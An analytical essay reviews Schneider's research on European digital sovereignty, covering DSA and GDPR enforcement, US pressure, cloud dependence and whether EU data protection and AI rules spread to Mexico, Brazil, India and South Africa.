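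The Commission issued the first DSA fine on 5 December 2025, two years after it opened proceedings against Elon Musk's platform X. It fined X 120 million euros for three breaches of transparency rules: its blue tick misled users about who had been verified, its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to data. The decision did not settle whether X does enough against disinformation or illegal content. A failure to do so would matter more under Schneider's democratic standard, and is much harder to prove.

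The companies are more answerable than they were in 2020, when the Commission had no comparable powers over how they designed their services. The evidence of this is much stronger for market conduct than for the threats to elections and public debate that Schneider began with.

### What should Europe do next?

Schneider published *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* in February 2025 with IE University in Madrid. It makes six recommendations:

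1. Strengthen digital diplomacy, with an ambassador for digital affairs and specialist attachés in EU delegations.
2. Bring trade, internal market and foreign policy together in one international digital strategy.
3. Offer countries in the Global South an alternative to Chinese infrastructure through Global Gateway, the EU's plan to invest 300 billion euros between 2021 and 2027.
4. Enforce the existing laws, with enough staff and closer cooperation between competition and data protection authorities.
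5. Form alliances with countries that also regulate platforms, such as Japan, South Korea and Canada.
6. Work with the Global South on another path to digital development, including public digital infrastructure for payments, health and education.

The shorter brief that followed in March, the Center for the Governance of Change's *Shaping the Digital Battleground* (2025), condenses these into four recommendations. It would place the new envoy under both the commissioner for technology and the EU's foreign policy chief. It also opposes deregulation more directly and warns that the Commission damaged its credibility by withdrawing two proposed laws, on liability for harm caused by AI and on the privacy of electronic communications.

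Most of these proposals concern foreign policy because, Schneider says, other responses to Europe's dependence look inwards and neglect alliances. She wants Europe to share technological sovereignty with its allies instead of seeking independence. Sharing it is more realistic than self-sufficiency, but the weight she gives to envoys is surprising, since a new ambassador would have done little to speed up the Irish data protection authority. The fourth recommendation matters most, because other governments have little reason to copy rules that the EU does not enforce, and Schneider makes enforcement a condition of global influence. She admits that Global Gateway has drawn criticism for relying heavily on existing programmes.

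### The Digital Omnibus and American pressure

In November 2025 the Commission moved in the direction that the March brief had warned against. It presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to existing digital laws. It proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

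In May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the Act, delaying parts of it and banning AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported. The ban followed worldwide outrage over images made with Musk's chatbot Grok. The Greens/EFA parliamentary group, whose amendment introduced the ban, calls the rest of the package an attempt at deregulation "under the pretext of cutting red tape" in its statement *AI nudifier ban will protect women and children in EU*.

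If the Third Way means that individuals control their data, the proposed changes to the GDPR are a more serious retreat than a delay to the AI Act. The Commission wanted to narrow what counts as personal data, so that the law would not cover information held by a company that cannot itself identify the person. This would permanently remove some data from the law's protection, whereas a delay to the AI Act ends on a fixed date. The Commission also wanted to make clear that developers can rely on their "legitimate interest", instead of consent, to train AI on personal data.

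The United States has pressed for such a retreat. In February 2025 the White House described foreign fines and rules for American technology companies as extortion and threatened tariffs in response. The EU replied that it would keep every option open. In September the Commission fined Google a further 2.95 billion euros over its advertising technology, and Donald Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. In December, weeks after the X decision, his government barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton, an architect of the DSA, from entering the country.

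The US government argues that the rules are protectionist. Schneider answers that they set standards of conduct for dominant companies of any nationality. The wording of the laws supports her, but they mainly affect American companies. Of the first seven gatekeepers, five were American, one was Chinese, and the Dutch company Booking had an American parent. This is because American companies dominate the market, and a European company of the same size would face the same duties.

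It is hard to tell how far the threats have worked. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that American lobbying for deregulation has influenced the EU's priorities in applying the AI Act. But the Commission fined Google and X after the threats began, and European companies and governments wanted simpler rules for their own reasons.

### Do the rules hold back European firms?

The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi made the most influential version of this objection in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness. He found that Europe lagged in AI, cloud computing and venture capital, and called for simpler regulation, including of data protection, alongside much more investment. Two European developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had made a similar case in late 2023. They pressed their governments for lighter treatment under the AI Act,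 and those governments then proposed major exemptions for the large models that other AI products are built on, according to the Green European Journal.

Schneider replies, following Anu Bradford, that a fragmented market and a shortage of risk capital explain more of the gap than regulation does. Weaker rules could also undermine the trust that digital businesses need. The timing supports her first point, because Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated Europe well before the GDPR applied. The GDPR therefore can't be the reason no European company took their place.

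The GDPR may still make things harder for newcomers. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have depended on misusing data, but probably not all, and Schneider's reply does not address these losses. Large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers over more customers, so a law meant to restrain them may protect them from competitors.

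The best answer is to simplify procedures without weakening rights. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, based on interviews with companies and civil society groups, notes that Draghi himself later pointed to obstacles in how Europe implements and enforces its rules. Clear standards and a single authority to deal with help a small firm much more than a law whose deadlines keep moving, especially if the firm has already paid to comply.

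### Can Europe be sovereign on American technology?

In her 2025 chapter, Schneider cites an estimate that American companies control 90 per cent of Europe's cloud infrastructure, the remote computers on which businesses and public offices store data and run software. Other estimates are somewhat lower, but European providers have only a small share by any estimate. Schneider also concedes that Europe is behind in AI and that some of the leaders appear to be too far ahead to catch.

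This dependence limits what law can achieve. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American providers even when the servers are in Europe. In June 2025 a Microsoft manager told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the US government without French consent. A provider might also stop its service. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied cutting off the court itself.

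*Beyond LEGO* (2025), published by Clingendael and IE University, therefore calls for regulation, more varied suppliers and targeted investment in European alternatives. FEPS's *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era* (2026) goes further, arguing that control of chips, cloud services and data networks now determines geopolitical influence. Fabrizia Benini described Europe's dependence as dangerous at a conference session summarised in Digital Watch's *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

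Europe has tried to build an alternative before. Schneider's 2020 article presented GAIA-X, which Germany and France had launched in late 2019, as something like a European data cloud. It never became one, and its members instead wrote common standards and labels so that data could move between existing providers. They also admitted Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as Chinese companies. The French cloud provider Scaleway left in November 2021 in protest at the large foreign firms' influence. GAIA-X's standards have helped companies exchange data within industries such as car manufacturing, but a business that follows them can still run everything on an American cloud.

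In 2025, Schneider argues that the EU should develop technology as well as regulate it. She supports public investment in AI with social and environmental conditions, wants governments to favour suitable technology in their purchasing, and suggests that in some sectors money may be better spent on basic research than on racing American and Chinese leaders. Public purchasing is the most practical of these proposals because European governments already spend heavily on software and cloud services, and it would give a European supplier the steady income that GAIA-X did not provide.

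Europe can still control a good deal through rules, even without its own technology. Meta's software is American, but it changed its advertising in Europe because it wants to keep its European customers. The threat of losing those customers works on companies that want to sell in Europe, but not on a foreign government that orders those companies to hand over data or stop a service.

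## Do Mexico, Brazil, India and South Africa follow Europe's example?

Companies that want to keep European customers can also change what they do in the rest of the world. Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, and it explains how the EU can claim worldwide influence despite having few large platforms of its own. Schneider examined the effect in data protection, first in Mexico and later also in Brazil, India and South Africa.

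### How European rules spread

The idea comes from California. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described how carmakers had responded to the strict emission standards that California set in the 1980s. They could not afford to lose such a large market and did not want to build two kinds of car, so they met the stricter standard throughout the United States and later elsewhere. Vogel called this the California effect. Schneider applies the same reasoning to the GDPR, in three steps:

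1. The law covers foreign companies. Wherever a company is based, it must follow the GDPR when it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.
2. Leaving costs too much. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and no global platform wants to give them up.
3. One standard can be cheaper than several. A company that has already built a system for Europe may prefer to use it everywhere.

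Europe's data protection law covers data that a company's European offices handle, wherever the people concerned live, but it generally doesn't cover a foreign company's dealings with customers outside Europe. Someone in Mexico City therefore usually benefits only if a company chooses to apply the European rules worldwide. That choice saves the company the cost of a second system, but the company gives up whatever it could earn under looser rules elsewhere. For secure storage, the saving probably outweighs the lost earnings. For advertising profiles, looser rules are worth a lot of money, and software can treat users differently by country far more cheaply than a factory can build two kinds of car. Meta, for example, agreed to offer a free version with less personalised advertising, but only to Europeans.

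Bradford calls it the "de facto" Brussels effect when companies adopt EU rules, and the "de jure" effect when legislators elsewhere write similar rules into law. Exporters that already follow EU rules may lobby for such laws at home so that their domestic competitors have to follow them too. Governments also have a reason to adopt similar rules, because companies can send personal data to a country without further authorisation once the European Commission has declared its data protection adequate. The two effects can occur separately. A country can copy the GDPR and never enforce it, while people in a country with no such law can still benefit if a company applies EU rules worldwide.

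### Mexico's hybrid model

Schneider did two months of fieldwork in Mexico City in early 2020. She called the Mexican model hybrid because the country followed the United States in business matters and Europe in data protection.

Mexico had two data protection laws, and the 2017 law for the public sector was stronger than the 2010 law for the private sector. The drafters of the 2017 law modelled it on the GDPR before the GDPR applied. They required public bodies to build data protection into their systems from the start and to make the most protective settings the default. The private-sector law lacked these requirements and did not extend to foreign firms, so Google, Facebook and Uber could argue that Mexican law did not bind them because their legal seat was in California or the Netherlands. Some Mexican companies threatened to move their data centres to the United States if the authorities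 enforced the rules too strictly.

The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, forbids its members to require companies to use local data centres as a condition of doing business. Mexico therefore cannot insist that data about its citizens stay in the country. Data in the United States are subject to American law and accessible to American intelligence services, as Schneider points out in her chapter for *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Demokratie*, edited by Bogner, Decker and colleagues (2022). Mexico could still extend its law to every company that serves Mexicans, although Schneider thought the agreement might prevent this. The GDPR covers American companies without requiring them to store data in Europe, and Mexico could do the same.

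Schneider also argued that Mexico's market was too small to threaten large platforms. That is less convincing, since Facebook alone had 86 million users there. Mexico's dependence on trade with the United States, which she mentions, is a better explanation.

Mexico's competition authority, COFECE, was cautious. It stopped Walmart from buying the delivery app Cornershop, but it did not want to discourage start-ups, and its commissioners hoped that financial technology firms would challenge the few companies that dominated banking.

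### What happened to the Mexican authorities

The European half of Mexico's hybrid model depended on INAI, the authority for transparency and data protection, which had been autonomous since 2014. About 100 of its staff were responsible for data protection at more than four million companies. In 2018 INAI received only 251 complaints, partly because few Mexicans knew their rights. It later became more active, and in 2022 it opened 119 cases and completed 78, imposing fines of about 2.8 million euros in total, mostly on media companies, banks and insurers. Many companies challenged their fines in court.

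President Andrés Manuel López Obrador set out to abolish INAI, and a constitutional reform did so in December 2024 under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum. The reform also dissolved six other autonomous bodies. The government said it wanted simpler, more efficient administration. New data protection laws for the public and private sectors took effect in March 2025. They kept most existing rights and duties but put the ministry for anti-corruption and good governance in charge, so a government department now supervises how the government handles citizens' data.

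Mexico had been close to obtaining an adequacy decision from the EU. Schneider thinks this is probably no longer possible because Mexico's data protection authority has lost its independence. Many of INAI's experienced staff had also left while its future was uncertain.

The same reform abolished COFECE. Its successor, the National Antimonopoly Commission, started work in October 2025. It has technical independence but falls under the economy ministry.

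These changes expose a weakness in the hybrid label, which describes where Mexico's rules came from. The rules on paper are still fairly European, but an independent authority is essential to the European model, and Mexico no longer has one. Mexico gave it up for domestic political reasons, not to become more like the United States, and a comparison of foreign models can easily miss such reasons.

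### The four-country study

Schneider's 2025 chapter in the volume edited by Friedewald and colleagues draws on fieldwork between 2020 and 2025, with three months each in Mexico, Brazil, India and South Africa. She interviewed 120 people, including officials, academics, think tank staff, industry experts and digital rights campaigners, using a prepared list of topics. She then labelled passages of the material by theme and applied qualitative content analysis.

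According to the University of Hamburg, Schneider stayed in both Brazil and India in early 2022. Brazil then had a different president and its data protection authority was not yet autonomous, while India had not yet passed its data protection law. Her findings on later events in both countries must therefore rest largely on documents and press reports.

All four countries recognise privacy as a fundamental right. The table shows how far each had turned that right into law by the end of 2025, and what each had done about AI.

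| Country | Data protection law | Who supervises it | AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | New laws for the private and public sectors, March 2025 | A government ministry | No general AI law |
| Brazil | General law of 2018, close to the GDPR | ANPD, autonomous since October 2022 | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024; the lower house had not yet voted |
| India | Act of 2023; most duties apply from May 2027 | A board that the government appoints | Voluntary guidelines, November 2025 |
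| South Africa | Act of 2013, enforced since 2021 | The independent Information Regulator | A policy framework, but no AI law |

**Brazil** follows Europe most closely. Its data protection authority, ANPD, grew from 50 employees in 2021 to 141 in 2024, but by autumn 2024 it had issued only seven warnings and sanctions, mostly against public bodies, despite thousands of complaints. It has been bolder with foreign technology companies. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI or face a daily fine of about 8,000 euros. Although the fine was trivial for Meta, the company agreed to give users clearer information and a way to object, and ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August. In January 2025 ANPD stopped Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, from paying people in cryptocurrency for iris scans, after the company had already registered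 400,000 Brazilians.

In August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X because it had not removed certain far-right accounts and had no legal representative in the country. Within days, the rival network Bluesky gained two million Brazilian users. After about five weeks Elon Musk gave in, paid a fine of some five million dollars and appointed a representative. X had 21 million users in Brazil, a quarter of Facebook's number in Mexico. The outcome shows that a country outside Europe can put pressure on a platform if its institutions are willing to block it. But X is a much easier target than WhatsApp. Many poorer Brazilians have phone contracts that do not count the use of Meta's services, including WhatsApp, against their data allowance, and Schneider doubts that any government would dare to end this arrangement.

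**South Africa** uses the European example most directly. Its Information Regulator reprimanded WhatsApp for treating South Africans worse than Europeans, particularly for sharing their data with Facebook without letting them object, and issued an enforcement notice in September 2024. The regulator resolved 616 of 895 complaints in the 2022/23 financial year and imposed its first fines in 2023, mainly on public bodies. With 90 employees and an annual budget of about 4.8 million euros, it has little capacity for long disputes with large companies. The maximum fine is about 482,000 euros, whereas Ireland's authority fined Meta 1.2 billion euros under the GDPR.

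**India** is the weakest case for European influence. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, but parliament needed four drafts and six years to pass a law. The law gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, but allows the government wide exemptions for security and public order. Schneider calls Indian data protection something of a façade so far. However, some of her criticism concerns an earlier draft, including her objection to "deemed consent", a vague concept that parliament replaced with a list of permitted uses. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, after she had finished the chapter, and gave companies 18 months to comply with most of them.

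India also promotes its own model, a "Fourth Way" that it presented during its G20 presidency in 2023. The model is based on digital public infrastructure, meaning basic identification and payment systems that the state provides or organises. More than 1.2 billion people are registered with Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Brazil's payment system Pix follows a similar approach. The model gives people access to services without an American or Chinese platform, but it also gives the state a very large identity database, which makes the exemptions in India's data protection law more worrying.

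In all four countries, Schneider found officials, scholars and campaigners who valued the EU's efforts but wanted to adapt its rules, and some rejected parts of them. Campaigners in several countries oppose a right to be forgotten because corrupt politicians could use it to hide reports about their past. Mexico's branch of the free speech organisation Article 19 also rejects Germany's law against online hatred.

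### Do similar laws prove European influence?

Schneider counts 167 countries with data protection laws by 2025, up from 120 in her 2020 article. These counts are weak evidence of the GDPR's influence. South Africa passed its law in 2013, three years before the EU adopted the GDPR. Mexico's private-sector law is even older and follows the EU's 1995 data protection directive, so European influence there began long before the GDPR, which usually gets the credit.

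Another source is the Council of Europe, a separate organisation in Strasbourg with more members than the EU. Its Convention 108, from 1981, is a binding treaty on data protection that countries outside Europe can join. Mexico joined in 2018, after Uruguay. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave calls the convention's influence the "Strasbourg effect". A law that contains the convention's principles will look much like EU law even if its drafters never studied the GDPR.

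The best evidence that a country copied Europe is a distinctive provision adopted soon after Europe developed it. Mexico's public-sector law contains such provisions on protective design and default settings. Brazil's 2018 law also closely resembles the GDPR, but it followed years of debate among politicians, lawyers, companies and campaigners. Brazil has since had another reason to strengthen its data protection authority, because it wants to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Schneider is right that the GDPR influenced legislation in these countries, but her study cannot separate its effect from those of other causes.

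Interviews are a good way to learn why enforcement is weak. Schneider learned that authorities lack trained staff, lose employees and fear the cost of losing in court. Platforms' threats to withdraw their services also deter regulators, although she considers withdrawal very unlikely in countries with so many future customers. But people who work on data protection are more likely than others to admire European law. The eight interviewees named in her 2022 chapter come from government, universities and campaign groups, and none represents a company.

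Interviews are also a poor way to find out whether companies apply EU standards worldwide. Researchers would have to compare what the same app collects in different countries. In *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, Schneider already doubted this part of Bradford's theory, citing anecdotal evidence that platforms adjust their services to local law. The WhatsApp case supports her doubts. She adds that new national laws may encourage differences between countries, because a company can lower its standards to what each country requires.

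Her overall conclusion, that Europe provides a guide while enforcement lags behind, is well supported for legislation and much less so for company behaviour.

### Does the effect extend to AI?

Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that Europe has less influence over AI than it had over data protection and online services. The Brussels effect is passive because it relies on the European market's appeal. Governments now compete over AI with subsidies and export controls, and the EU finds it harder to agree on an industrial policy than on a law. Many countries also want their own AI companies and language models trained on their own languages. Inside Europe, businesses and politicians complain that the AI Act is too burdensome.

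The last point became stronger when the EU delayed parts of the Act in 2026, because it is hard to copy a law that the EU is still revising. The wish for national AI is a weaker argument, because a country can build its own language model and still regulate it by European rules. Brazil's Senate did follow the EU in sorting AI systems by risk. India chose voluntary guidelines, and neither Mexico nor South Africa had passed a general AI law by the end of 2025.

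Training a large model is so expensive that a developer has good reason to train one version for the whole world, which would spread any European rule about training. But a developer can also keep one product out of Europe while still offering others there. Meta did this in July 2024 with a model that handles images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

Schneider's findings on enforcement probably apply to AI too, since some of the same understaffed authorities will enforce the rules. Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, is due to coordinate the country's AI regulation and expects 200 more employees for it. Her findings on the spread of European law are harder to apply to AI, because AI regulation lacks the decades of treaties and earlier laws that data protection had behind it.

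Mok wants the EU to replace the Brussels effect with a "Brussels Agenda", under which it would actively shape international standards and defend a role for researchers, companies and civil society in setting them. This is close to the digital diplomacy that Schneider recommends.

### A non-aligned alternative

Schneider goes further in *Building a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement*, a 2025 essay for the Körber-Stiftung, a German foundation. She proposes that Europe and countries of the Global South cooperate to avoid dependence on either the United States or China. They could still trade and work with both. The essay marks 70 years since the Bandung Conference, where 29 African and Asian countries opposed the division of the world into Cold War blocs.

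Ortiz Freuler (2025) used the idea before Schneider did, calling for a "Non-Aligned Tech Movement" in *Re-networking digital infrastructure* in February 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's page on the appeal (2025) names the scholars Nick Couldry and Paola Ricaurte as members of the movement.

Schneider's version combines regulation of the large platforms with public support for alternatives. Members would share open-source software and public infrastructure, buy from local suppliers, and develop small AI models for particular sectors instead of competing to build the largest ones. Germany and the EU would set up forums where countries compare laws and help each other enforce them. The EU would also extend its digital partnerships, which so far include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, to countries in the Global South.

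Countries have a strong reason to act together because one acting alone is easy to punish. In 2025 the United States imposed a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian exports and demanded, among other things, that Brazil drop its rules for social networks. Canada gave up its tax on digital services under similar pressure. Meta threatened to leave Nigeria after the country fined it 220 million dollars.

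It is less clear what would hold the members together. Schneider wants a movement that gives both countries and individuals more control over data, but India's government has used its data protection law to keep broad powers for itself. Brazil, India and South Africa also belong to BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia. Schneider also asks Europe to share power and resources and to acknowledge its colonial past, but she does not say how much money it should provide or who would decide how to spend it. Open-source software would reduce some dependence, but it would still run on foreign chips and often in American data centres.

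Help with enforcement is the most practical part of the proposal, and it could start without a new movement. European authorities have years of experience with WhatsApp's data sharing, and their files and legal arguments would help a South African regulator with 90 employees. Such help would not have saved INAI, because Mexico's own government wanted to close it.
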